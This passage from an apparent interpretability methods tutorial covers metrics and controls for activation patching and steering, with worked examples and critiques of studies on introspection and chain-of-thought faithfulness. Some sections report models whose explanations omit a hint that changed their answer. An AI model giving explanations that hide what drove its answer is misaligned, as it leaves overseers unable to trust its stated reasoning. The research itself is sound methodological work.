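| KL divergence from the clean run | Sum over all tokens of P_clean × ln(P_clean / P) | Whether the change concerned the answer |

The logit difference equals ln P(Rome) − ln P(Paris), because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same number from both, so the logits of other tokens don't affect it. This is usually an advantage, since "The Colosseum is in" can also continue with " the" or " Italy", and a small shift among those tokens is unrelated to which city the model recalls.

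Probability is easier to read but can hide components that work against the right answer. On the corrupted prompt, the probability of "Rome" may already be near zero, so a component that suppresses it can barely lower it further. The IOI circuit contains two such heads, called negative name movers. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads after swapping a name, they found both using the logit difference or KL divergence, but only one using probability. Two heads are a small sample, but the result is unsurprising because probability can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference.

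Rank is useful when the answer is far from the top, because a word can move from 20,000th place to 500th while its probability stays negligible. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tracks the ranks of words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" across the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, on 144 cases that describe a hazard. Once a word reaches first place, though, its rank is the same whether its probability is 0.2 or 0.99. Counting how often the top token changes has the same weakness, because a patch that cuts the top token's lead from 4 points to 0.1 counts as having no effect.

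KL divergence compares whole distributions, so it needs no designated answer, but it can also pick up differences that do not affect which answer the model gives. Ding and Zhang gave Qwen2.5-7B 30 pairs of questions, with cause and effect swapped within each pair, and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the two versions. Removing one direction from the activations cut the divergence by 96%. When they moved activations along the same direction on 80 items, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. They treat this result as inconclusive at that sample size, and removing a direction is a different intervention from moving along it. Still, a reader who saw only the 96% figure would have expected the direction to have much more control over the answer than they found.

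### The normalised effect

To compare patches across prompts, researchers usually divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the score (Rome minus Paris) is +4 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch from clean into corrupted raises the score to +1.1, so it recovers (1.1 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.59 of the gap. A value of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. When the patch goes from corrupted into clean, the same formula gives 1 for no change and 0 for a drop all the way to the corrupted score.

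Values can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* leaves them unchanged, which is sensible because rounding negative values up to 0 would hide patches that worsen the result.

The result also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing by the gap. Suppose a patch moves the score by 0.5 on two prompt pairs, one with a gap of 7 and the other with a gap of 0.5. Dividing each movement by its own gap gives effects of 0.07 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.54. Dividing the total movement by the total gap gives 1.0 / 7.5 = 0.13. The first method gives a pair that the model hardly distinguishes as much weight as the other pair, so a paper should state which method it used.

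### A harmful patch that looks like a recovery

A second hypothetical patch damages the model so badly that the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" drop to the same low value. Their difference moves from −3 to 0, giving a normalised effect of 3/7, or 0.43, which could be mistaken for partial recovery.

The tables below complete the example, assuming that all other tokens together have the same weight as one token with a logit of 13 and that their relative proportions stay fixed.

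| Run | z(Rome) | z(Paris) | Difference | P(Rome) | P(Paris) | ln P(Rome) | ln P(Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.0 | 10.0 | +4.0 | 0.721 | 0.013 | −0.33 | −4.33 |
| Corrupted | 11.0 | 14.0 | −3.0 | 0.035 | 0.705 | −3.35 | −0.35 |
| Useful patch | 13.1 | 12.0 | +1.1 | 0.447 | 0.149 | −0.81 | −1.91 |
| Harmful patch | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −7.00 | −7.00 |

| Normalised effect measured by | Useful patch | Harmful patch |
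|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| P(Rome) − P(Paris) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| P(Rome) | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| ln P(Rome) | 0.84 | −1.21 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0.91 | −1.11 |

The harmful patch makes "Rome" about 38 times less likely than in the corrupted run, and 99.8% of the probability goes to unrelated tokens. Both difference scores still improve, because the model loses its preference for "Paris". Scoring by the probability of "Rome" gives −0.05, which a reader could easily mistake for no effect. Only the log probability and the KL divergence show how much damage the patch did.

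The remedy is to report each answer's log probability alongside the logit difference. The useful patch raises ln P(Rome) and lowers ln P(Paris), as expected for a shift from Paris to Rome, while the harmful patch lowers both. All three numbers come from the same forward pass, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports them all.

*Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow conditional rules with two possible answers, A and B, uses a threshold instead. It counts a patch as flipping the answer only if A and B together keep a probability of at least 0.30. In the invented example, the useful patch would pass because it leaves 0.60 on the two cities, and the harmful one would fail because it leaves 0.002. A patch that cut the total from 0.95 to 0.35 would also pass, so the log probabilities are still the more informative check.

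### Yes or No against A or B

Even with a sound score, the answer format can change the result. Ding and Zhang tested models on the same 80 items in two formats. In one, the models answered "Yes" or "No" to whether one event causes another. In the other, they chose between the two possible directions of cause and effect, labeled A and B. Accuracy rose from 17.5% with Yes/No to 100% with A/B for Qwen2.5-7B, from 45% to 95% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 50% to 100% for Mistral-7B.

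The right answer in this comparison was always "Yes" or "A", so a preference for "A" could have raised one score and a preference for "No" could have lowered the other. A further test on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that a preference for "A" is unlikely to explain the large gain on its own. Option A read "Yes" followed by the causal claim, and option B read "No" followed by its denial. A was still always right, but accuracy stayed below 40%. The gain therefore seems to depend on what the options contain. The study does not isolate the effect of the answer tokens, because choosing between two directions is a different question from accepting or denying one. Running both option orders would have measured the letter preference directly.

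They also tried to repair wrong Yes/No answers by patching. For each of 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, they replaced the final token's activation in layer 27 with one from a donor question that agreed with common sense and that the model answered correctly. In 40 cases, the donor had the same causal structure as the item. The table shows how many answers each patch corrected.

| Activation used at layer 27 | Correct answers out of 42 |
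|---|---|
| The item's own | 0 |
| Original plus the average difference between donors and items | 8 |
| From a randomly chosen other item | 13 |
| From the matched donor | 24 |

Ding and Zhang's choice of layer undermines their conclusion that the donor's activation carries enough information to correct more than half of the answers. Layer 27 is the model's last, and the next-token logits depend only on its output at the final position. Overwriting that output should make the model give the donor's answer, whatever the original question was. The 24 corrections may therefore just be the items whose right answer happened to match the donor's. Patching an earlier layer, or reporting results separately for donors that answered "Yes" and "No", would help to show whether the activation carried more than the donor's answer.

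### Rewording the question and relabelling the options

Zhao and colleagues directly tested whether their results held when they changed the format. They looked for small sets of neurons that influence the decision between "healthy" and "impaired" in eight audio-language models, five of which performed well enough to study. In the four strongest cases, setting 0.5% of the MLP neurons to zero shifted the log-odds between the two answers by 1.6 to 2.6. Zeroing random sets of the same size shifted them by at most 0.17 on average.

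They then reworded the prompt and, separately, replaced the letters with numbers. All four effects remained statistically significant. In two of the models, they also zeroed the neurons at only some positions in the prompt, and the effect was largest at the question and options that follow the recording. This pattern held after the rewording but weakened with numeric labels, so the evidence that these neurons influence the decision is stronger than the evidence about where in the prompt they do so.

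Both of their main measures use only the logits of the two option labels, so neither would detect probability moving from both labels to other tokens, as in the harmful patch above. Reporting the total probability on the two labels as well would be useful.

### Comparing prompts that call for different kinds of token

Format can also mislead when a researcher compares two sets of texts. Suppose that disturbing a model's early layers harms its predictions on maths more than on encyclopedia articles, relative to disturbing its late layers. Li and colleagues show that this result can come from the tokens the model has to predict in each set, so it does not establish that the early layers specialise in maths.

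They used solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K and Wikipedia articles from Wikitext. In either the first or the last third of the layers, they moved every activation 20% of the way towards its average for that dataset and position. They then compared the model's top prediction with the token three places beyond the visible text. Their measure was the extra loss of accuracy on maths from disturbing the early layers, minus the extra loss from disturbing the late ones.

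| Model | All tokens | Spaces and line breaks only | Without spaces and line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | +0.518 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | +0.822 | −0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2b | +0.042 | +0.716 | −0.013 |

The positive result came entirely from whitespace, which made up 8% to 10% of the target tokens in the maths solutions and under 3% in the articles. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths texts, whatever the right token was. This raised their accuracy on whitespace in those texts from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, so the damage looked like an improvement. Across five pairs of text collections that a tokenizer check had rated at medium or high risk of this problem, removing whitespace turned all 14 positive results negative.

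Scoring three tokens ahead is unusual and probably exaggerates the problem, since the untouched models hardly ever predicted whitespace correctly at that distance. A related problem appeared when Li and colleagues blended in activations from other texts and scored ordinary next-token prediction. On content words, such as nouns and verbs, five models showed a small early-layer effect for maths, between +0.009 and +0.015. The untouched models already predicted more of these words correctly in the maths texts, so blending could make more correct predictions wrong. After Li and colleagues separated the words that each model had predicted correctly from the rest, and weighted the two groups equally across the collections, the effect ranged from −0.003 to +0.003 and was indistinguishable from zero.

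Comparing two kinds of prompt can lead to the same error. If the answers in one set are cities and those in the other are numbers that follow a separate space token, an intervention may affect the two sets differently for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Researchers can guard against this by matching the type of answer token and the untouched model's accuracy across the two sets, and by recording both for every prompt.

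## Control prompts: do the other answers stay as they were?

Whether a sentence serves as a positive prompt or a control depends on the hypothesis being tested. If a steering vector encodes the city where a landmark stands, adding it should change the model's answer to "The Pantheon is in" as well as "The Colosseum is in". But if a researcher claims to have changed only where the model places the Colosseum, the model should still answer "Rome" for the Pantheon. To choose controls, a researcher lists the other explanations for the expected result and, for each one, finds a prompt where that explanation predicts a change and the hypothesis does not.

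### Four kinds of control prompt

The table assumes an intervention that is meant to move the Colosseum, and nothing else, from Rome to Paris.

| Kind of control | Example | Answer that should stay | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format and answer tokens, tested content absent | "The capital of Italy is" | Rome | The intervention promotes "Paris" wherever a city could follow |
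| Same subject, another attribute | "The Colosseum is made of" | stone | The model now treats the Colosseum as a different landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower |
| Nearby subject, same attribute | "The Pantheon is in" | Rome | The intervention moves every Roman landmark to Paris |
| Unrelated task | "Two plus two equals" | four | The intervention damages the model in general |

Unrelated tasks are the easiest controls to pass, since even a vector that promotes "Paris" in every sentence about a place will not change arithmetic answers. Controls on related topics are harder to pass, but their answers can also change for legitimate reasons. A model that places the Colosseum in Paris might reasonably stop saying that the Romans built it. Before running the test, researchers should therefore decide which answers have to stay the same.

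When a control prompt has different answer tokens, researchers should measure both the probability of "stone", which should not fall, and that of "Paris", which should not rise. If "Paris" rose from 0.001% to 1%, its probability would have increased a thousandfold even though "stone" would still be far ahead.

The CounterFact dataset helped to establish these controls. Meng and colleagues built it in 2022 to test methods that rewrite a fact in a model's weights, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its records include prompts about neighbouring subjects with the same original answer, such as the Louvre, and an edit passes if the model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome" on these prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning taught models the new fact but often changed the neighbours' answers too. In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed that this test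 was too lenient. When they put the edited fact before the neighbour prompts, methods that had seemed to change only the target fact changed many more of the neighbours' answers.

Huang and colleagues applied the other-attribute control to activations in *RAVEL* (2024). They patched part of a city's representation from one prompt into another, then asked about attributes such as the city's country, continent and language. The cause score is the share of tests in which the targeted attribute switches to the other city's value, and the isolate score is the share in which the remaining attributes stay the same. The overall score averages the two. Copying the whole representation would score roughly 1 on cause and 0 on isolate, while changing nothing would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolate, so two useless methods would both average about 0.5. A paper should report the two scores separately. SAEBench,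 a 2025 benchmark for methods that break activations down into interpretable features, includes a version of this test.

### Subtracting the change on the controls

When positive and control prompts share the same answer tokens, their changes can be subtracted:

specific effect = change on positive prompts − change on control prompts

Statisticians call the result a difference in differences.

Suppose a researcher thinks a vector makes the model place landmarks in Italy, and tests it on 100 questions such as "Is the Louvre in Italy?". The controls are 100 questions about the same landmarks, but unrelated to Italy, whose true answer is "no", such as "Is the Louvre a bridge?".

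| Questions | "Yes" without the vector | "Yes" with the vector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the landmark in Italy? | 10% | 50% | +40 points |
| Control questions, true answer "no" | 12% | 50% | +38 points |
| Specific effect | | | +2 points |

Without the control questions, the researcher would have reported a 40-point effect on what the model believes about Italy. Nearly all of that effect comes from a general push towards "yes", and the remaining 2 points may be noise. If the change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the difference between target and control questions is about −4 to +8 points, and detecting a true 2-point effect reliably would take roughly 1,600 questions of each kind.

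Some controls should also have "yes" as their true answer, such as "Is the Louvre a museum?". On these questions, a push towards "yes" would raise the probability of "yes", but an intervention that only made the model less sure of everything would lower it. On questions whose answer is "no", both effects would raise it.

### Asking a model whether it notices an injected concept

This confound is now a central issue in research on whether models can report their own internal states. The best-known experiment is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025. Lindsey added vectors for 50 words, such as "dust" and "poetry", to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into it on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one. At the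 best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time.

In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. Because no vector was present, these trials cannot show whether the vector itself makes the models say "yes" whatever the question. To test that, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" did not rise. The trials without an injection were still needed, because some variants trained to avoid refusals, and models with no training beyond next-word prediction, often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected.

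False positives also depend on how the question is worded. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested it had noticed the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Neither model gave any false positives with the original prompt or with a version that claimed injections were rare. Asking whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, produced more false positives and fewer correct detections.

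*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Without an injection, there were 0 false positives in 30 trials for Qwen and 0 in 50 for Llama, which is compatible with true rates of up to about 10% and 6%. With an injection, the share of coherent replies that reported a thought varied by layer, from 3.6% to 53.9% for Qwen and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama.

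The test for a general bias used 20 questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", with 750 injected runs per question and model. For each model, the rate of "yes" answers rose noticeably on only one of the questions it had answered "no" without an injection. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7% of runs, and Llama said that snakes have eyelids in 11.2%. The fruit result may have a specific cause, since "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses about which concept had been injected.

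Unlike the detection question, these questions do not tell the model that a researcher is altering it or that the answer is "yes" half of the time. When Lederman and Mahowald kept the detection question's introduction and changed only the claim, the model said "yes" much more often. With an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of coherent replies. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, a claim it always rejected without an injection. They put the detection rate for real injections at 30% to 60% in comparable settings, so the format explains a substantial part of the effect but probably not all of it.

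Another of Lederman and Mahowald's controls shows how a mismatch in prompt length can mislead. They showed the model a transcript of the experiment and asked whether some other model had received an injection, which it had no way of knowing. At many layers, it said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. At some early layers, it said "yes" much less often, and an earlier version of the paper took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. But the transcript made the prompt much longer. When they put the question about the model itself into the same long format, the rate of "yes" at those layers also fell. With a shorter question about another model, the rate rose again, though it often stayed below the rate for the model itself. They are now less confident in that interpretation.

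### Controls that had little room to move

The answer to a control question can also stay at "no" because "yes" was almost impossible before the intervention. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, raises this objection to the factual questions in Anthropic's study. The invented example below shows the problem. It uses the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", ignores all other answers, and gives the probability of "yes" as a percentage.

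| | No injection | Both scores rise by 4 | Both scores shrink by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | −2 (12%) | +2 (88%) | −1 (27%) |
| "Is the Earth flat?" | −8 (0.03%) | −4 (1.8%) | −4 (1.8%) |
| Specific effect in logits | | 0 | −3 |
| Specific effect in percentage points | | +74 | +13 |

If the injection raises both scores by 4, it has no specific effect on the detection question, even though the percentages suggest a 74-point effect. The post therefore compares changes in the logit difference. This works if injections change the logit difference by the same amount for every question, but the post's results suggest that they often weaken the model's existing preference. In that case, the control question's logit difference changes more because it started further from zero, and subtracting that change can hide a real effect on detection. In the last column,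 percentages and logit differences give effects with opposite signs.

Across the 14 open models in the post, the average specific effect was +0.013 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.16, but individual models ranged from −2.83 (Qwen-32B) to +4.14 (Qwen-1.7B). With models this far apart, such a narrow interval must come from counting many injections in each model as independent, so it gives little information about the effect in another model.

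The post also reversed the factual questions so that the correct answer was "yes", asking, for instance, whether the Earth is round. Several models moved towards "no", which fits a loss of confidence rather than a bias towards "yes", although a few moved further towards "yes". Two results from Lederman and Mahowald also fit a loss of confidence. Without an injection, Qwen said "yes" to two of their 20 questions, and with injections it said "yes" to those two only 54.0% and 51.5% of the time. This is weak support because they asked each question only once without an injection.

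The safest solution is to choose control questions on which the model starts out about as uncertain as it is on the question of interest. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injection shifted the answers to obvious questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, while it shifted the answer to the detection question by up to 39.1. But on questions with a clear answer that the model often gets wrong, answers shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they shifted more than on the detection question. With only the obvious questions as controls, almost the whole 39.1-point shift would have looked like introspection.

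*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) draws a conclusion that its control does not support. It asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it believed that 1+1=3, and compared the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" across three layers and four injection strengths. The score on this question averaged −0.006 and correlated almost perfectly with the score on the detection question (r = 0.999). The paper concludes that the model's "yes" to the detection question reflects real sensitivity to the injection. But a score near zero means that "yes" and "no" were about equally likely on average, when the model should have firmly rejected 1+1=3. The correlation shows that the two scores rose and fell together, as they would if the injection disturbed both answers. It doesn't show that the detection score changed more, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of either change.

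A control can also keep the detection question and change only which concept the researcher injects. *Introspection or entropy?* asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans, for example, after injecting either that concept or a very different one. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the concepts matched. Both conditions use the same question and have the same starting point, so this comparison avoids the problem of scale. The result agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's main conclusion that models can notice that something is unusual without reliably knowing what it is.

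### Thirty-three changed cases and thirty-three controls

Controls can also be cases in which the behaviour under study did not occur. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such controls in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* to look for the place where a misleading hint changes a model's answer. They gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the professor's option with it.

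They patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. Their score was the normalised effect for the margin between the correct option's logit and the hinted option's, limited to values between 0 and 1. Patching from a run in which the model knew the answer might raise this margin whether or not the hint had caused any harm. They therefore also patched cases in which the model had kept the correct answer despite the hint, and subtracted:

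contrast = mean restoration in changed cases − mean restoration in matched controls

Researchers compared 33 changed cases with 33 controls matched on question and subject, after excluding outputs that had reached the length limit. If a site carries the hint's influence, patching it should restore more in the changed cases than in the controls. They scanned 144 sites (six layers at the last 24 token positions) and found some with a positive contrast.

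Picking the best of 144 sites will usually produce a positive contrast by chance, so Li, Ma and colleagues ran two follow-up tests. In one, they patched the sites the scan had selected. In the other, they chose sites using some of the changed cases and tested them on the remaining cases and their controls. Both contrasts were negative, so neither test established greater restoration in the changed cases. Four other patching tests, which varied the layers and answer positions, did not establish it either.

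The normalised effect is divided by a gap that is probably much smaller in the controls, because their answers did not change. It therefore doesn't follow that the hint has less influence in the changed cases, or that no such site exists. The numbers below are invented.

| | Margin without hint | Margin with hint | Movement from patch | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed case | +4.0 | −3.0 | +3.5 | 3.5 / 7.0 = 0.50 |
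| Control | +4.0 | +3.5 | +0.4 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80 |

The patch moves the changed case almost nine times as far, but the contrast is −0.30. Limiting the score to between 0 and 1 adds another distortion. If random movements are much larger than the gap, about half the scores end up at 0 and half at 1, so a patch with no consistent effect averages 0.5. Li, Ma and colleagues warn about the varying gaps and the limits, and claim only that their methods did not isolate a compact mechanism. Comparing the raw movements in logits would avoid dividing by a different gap in each group.

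Choosing controls by their outcome also means that the groups may differ in both confidence and the hint's influence. The model was probably more confident from the start on questions where it kept its answer despite the hint. Matching the groups on the margin without the hint would reduce this difference in confidence.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

A few control prompts can reveal only the side effects the researcher thought to look for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead measured how steering one behaviour affected a fixed list of 67 behaviours, including refusal, empathy, giving examples and asking clarifying questions. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the steering vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, and the researchers counted only these as valid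 interventions.

For each vector, the models wrote four replies to each of 96 prompts at each of five steering strengths. The prompts came from six settings, 16 from each, ranging from coding to borderline-harmful requests. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues then fitted a line through the ratings for each prompt to estimate how much a behaviour changed as the strength increased. Multiplying the average slope by the range of strengths gives the total change in rating.

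The choice of prompts matters because a behaviour has to have a chance to appear. Steering might make a model much less willing to refuse, but a question about tardigrades would never show it. Ong and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that made a behaviour possible without asking for it, and screened each set before the main measurements. To be admitted, a set had to meet two conditions in a trial run:

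- Steering a behaviour had to change the rating of that behaviour.
- This change had to be at least 1.5 times the largest change in any other behaviour.

Suppose a vector for empathy raises the empathy rating by 0.6 points. The set passes if the largest other change is 0.3 (a ratio of 2) and fails if it is 0.5 (a ratio of 1.2). The first condition is a positive control, since a prompt set on which the intended effect doesn't appear is of little use for testing specificity. The second is more debatable because it rejects the prompts with the largest side effects relative to the intended one. The final results may therefore understate how strong side effects are on ordinary prompts. Ong and colleagues did not consult those results when choosing prompts, so they could not have searched for prompts that produced impressive side effects.

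Even so, between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed ratings by only about 0.007. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B came from a vector meant to make the model explain its policies more clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points. In all three models, about 64% of the variation in the effects followed one pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. A researcher who steers almost any behaviour should therefore check how elaborate the replies become.

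The ratings are less certain than the number of measurements suggests. A second model's scores correlated at 0.93 with the first's on the replies both rated. But when one author rated samples for 15 important behaviours, agreement with the model reached the required level for only four.

Comparing steering vectors can't replace these controls. Similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in their measured effects on each other's behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetrical measure of similarity can't predict both results, because it gives the same value in both directions. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal, so low similarity doesn't justify leaving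 out control prompts that the model should refuse.

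## Control interventions: would any disturbance of that size do?

The most common control intervention, a random vector of equal length, rules out only the simplest alternative explanation for an effect, that any disturbance of that size would produce it. Each of the other controls in the table rules out a different explanation.

| Control intervention | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
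| The run's own activation, patched back in | The patching code alters the output by itself |
| Random vector of equal length | Any push of that size changes the answer |
| Random vector matched to the covariance of real activations | Any push along a direction in which activations normally vary changes the answer |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | The fitting procedure finds an effective direction whatever the labels are |
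| Activation from an unrelated problem | Any foreign activation changes the answer |
| Other components that are equally active | Removing any busy component changes the answer |
| The same vector at another layer | The vector acts directly on the output, wherever it enters |
| Direction of an unrelated concept | Adding or removing any meaningful concept changes the answer |

### Patching a run with its own values

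The easiest check is to record an activation and patch it back into the same run. The logits should not change, so any difference points to a fault in the code. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) ran this check before patching activations between solutions to different maths problems.

Patching a run with its own values can't reveal that two prompts are misaligned, because a prompt always lines up with itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) deleted a sentence from one prompt of a pair, which shifted the position of every later token. Patching then gave an effect of about the expected size, but the shift caused it. When neutral text of the same token length replaced the sentence, the effect of the sentence's content was indistinguishable from zero.

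### Random vectors of equal length

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared a steering vector with two random ones. They trained a linear classifier to separate correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and used the classifier's weight vector as a correctness direction. They added this vector at layer 20 of Qwen2-7B-Instruct and measured the error rate on 617 held-out questions.

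Raising the strength of the correctness direction from −5 to +5 lowered the error rate by 9.1 percentage points, from 61% to 52%. The same change in strength moved the error rate by 0.8 points for a random direction and by 0.3 points for a random direction made perpendicular to the correctness direction. With 617 questions, each error rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither control shows a detectable effect. The untouched model's error rate was 56%, so only about 4 points of the drop came from improving the answers at positive strengths. The other 5 points came from making them worse at negative strengths. Across six models, the total change ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

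The perpendicular control adds little to the random one. Srivastav (2026) points out in *Steering the Language Axis* that random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction anyway. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 0.02.

Srivastav tested a direction that separates English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B, using random vectors as controls. With the direction added at layer 18, 99.4% of the characters in the model's replies to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% with random vectors of equal length. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, random vectors caused some drift between languages. A random control therefore needs to use the same model and layer as the test. These scores come from generated text, where even a random direction can change what a story is about.

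### The right vector at the wrong layer

A vector might promote "Paris" without involving any later component. The residual stream carries whatever is added to it through to the output, so a vector that resembles the output direction for "Paris" can raise that token's logit from almost any layer. If the vector works only within a certain range of layers, its effect more likely depends on components that read it there.

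Srivastav's layer-by-layer results are close to this control, but each layer had its own fitted vector. Steering Qwen from English to Chinese failed in the early layers, met strong resistance at layer 12 and worked well in layers 17 to 23. At layer 24, the last, a small push produced Chinese, but the text tended to collapse into repetition. A strict version of the control would add the vector fitted at layer 18 to a different layer, such as layer 6.

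Neighbouring layers will probably give similar results, so the comparison layer has to be some distance away. Activations tend to get longer in later layers, so a vector of fixed length disturbs them less. Researchers should therefore match the ratio of the vector's length to the length of the activation it changes, which Srivastav calculates as a measure of dose.

### Vectors that resemble real activations

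A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others. A uniformly random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them, so much of it may lie along directions to which later layers barely respond. To avoid this, researchers can use a covariance-matched vector, which they draw from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the recorded activations. It points mostly along the directions in which activations vary most.

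A direction fitted to shuffled labels is often a stricter control. For the city vector, the researcher would assign "Rome" and "Paris" to the landmarks at random and repeat the fitting procedure. The new vector comes from the same prompts, layer and algorithm but contains no consistent information about the city.

Eftekharizadeh used both controls to study whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on a hint that influenced the answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint made Llama-3.2-3B choose that option 63.8 percentage points more often, but only 0.43% of the explanations mentioned the hint.

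Eftekharizadeh looked for a hidden influence by comparing activations from prompts that named different options and fitting a direction for each change of option. The fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the variance in the differences between held-out prompts. Eftekharizadeh then erased the relevant direction at the token where the model gives its answer and measured the next-token probabilities just before the explanation begins. The effect was +0.0028 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself.

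The effect was tiny but clearly larger than that of covariance-matched directions in all three sets of random draws, even though erasing those directions removed about 1.9 times as much of the activation. Directions fitted to shuffled labels, however, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of about the same size as the original. The effect therefore failed Eftekharizadeh's preset test for specificity, which required a control to reproduce less than half of an effect, with 95% confidence. A researcher who used only the covariance-matched control would have reported the effect as specific.

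The two controls probably differ because covariance-matched vectors reflect all the variation among activations, much of which concerns the content of the questions, while the shuffled directions are built from differences between prompts that vary only in the hint. The shuffled directions can therefore capture whatever changes when the hint names a different option, regardless of which one. When a steering vector is the difference between the averages of two groups of prompts, shuffling the group labels gives something close to a covariance-matched vector, so running both controls adds little.

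Shuffling also changed which options the fitting procedure compared with each other, so the match was imperfect. Failing this control means only that this intervention gave no good evidence that explanations use the hint; they may still use it.

### Equal length does not mean an equal edit

Steering vectors of equal length move an activation equally far when added to it. Ablating different directions can move it by different amounts, because ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the chosen direction. If an activation is (10, 1), erasing the first coordinate removes 10 and erasing the second removes 1, although both directions have length 1. The size of a patch along a direction also varies, depending on how far apart the two runs are along it.

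This affected the one result that passed Eftekharizadeh's test. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the activation's component along the hint direction with its value from the other prompt had an effect of 0.00047, well above both controls. But these edits were about three times as large as those along the shuffled directions and twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched ones, which could account for the larger effect. Researchers should record the size of every edit and, where possible, choose control directions that produce edits of similar size.

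### Erasing an unrelated concept

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested whether erasing a false answer lets a model state the true one. They studied Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English that often accepts false assumptions, such as London being the capital of France. In 25 cases, the model went along with the falsehood even though the true answer was among the ten highest-ranked tokens read from its intermediate layers. They erased the direction for the false answer's token at every position in layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again. They then repeated the test with three other directions.

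| Direction erased | Answers corrected | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| False answer's token | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated token | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| True answer's token | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Two people judged the answers in the first two rows without knowing which direction had been erased. The zeros in the last two rows come from an automatic search for the correct word. This search tends to overcount corrected answers, so the zeros are probably reliable. Erasing the false answer also made 3 of the 25 answers worse.

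Each control changed some outputs, but the controls disturbed the model less than the main intervention did. Erasing the random and unrelated directions probably removed very little of the activation. Davide and Collovà rely on erasing the direction of the true answer's token to rule out that the main intervention works just by disturbing the model more. However, this control could hardly have corrected an answer, because it removes the word that a correction needs. When they erased this direction in 116 cases where the model had answered correctly, the model no longer gave the true answer in 99 of them.

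A harder test would be to erase the direction for another wrong answer that is plausible in context, such as a third capital city, with an edit of similar size. If the true answer still did not appear, that would show that the effect depends on removing the particular falsehood in the prompt.

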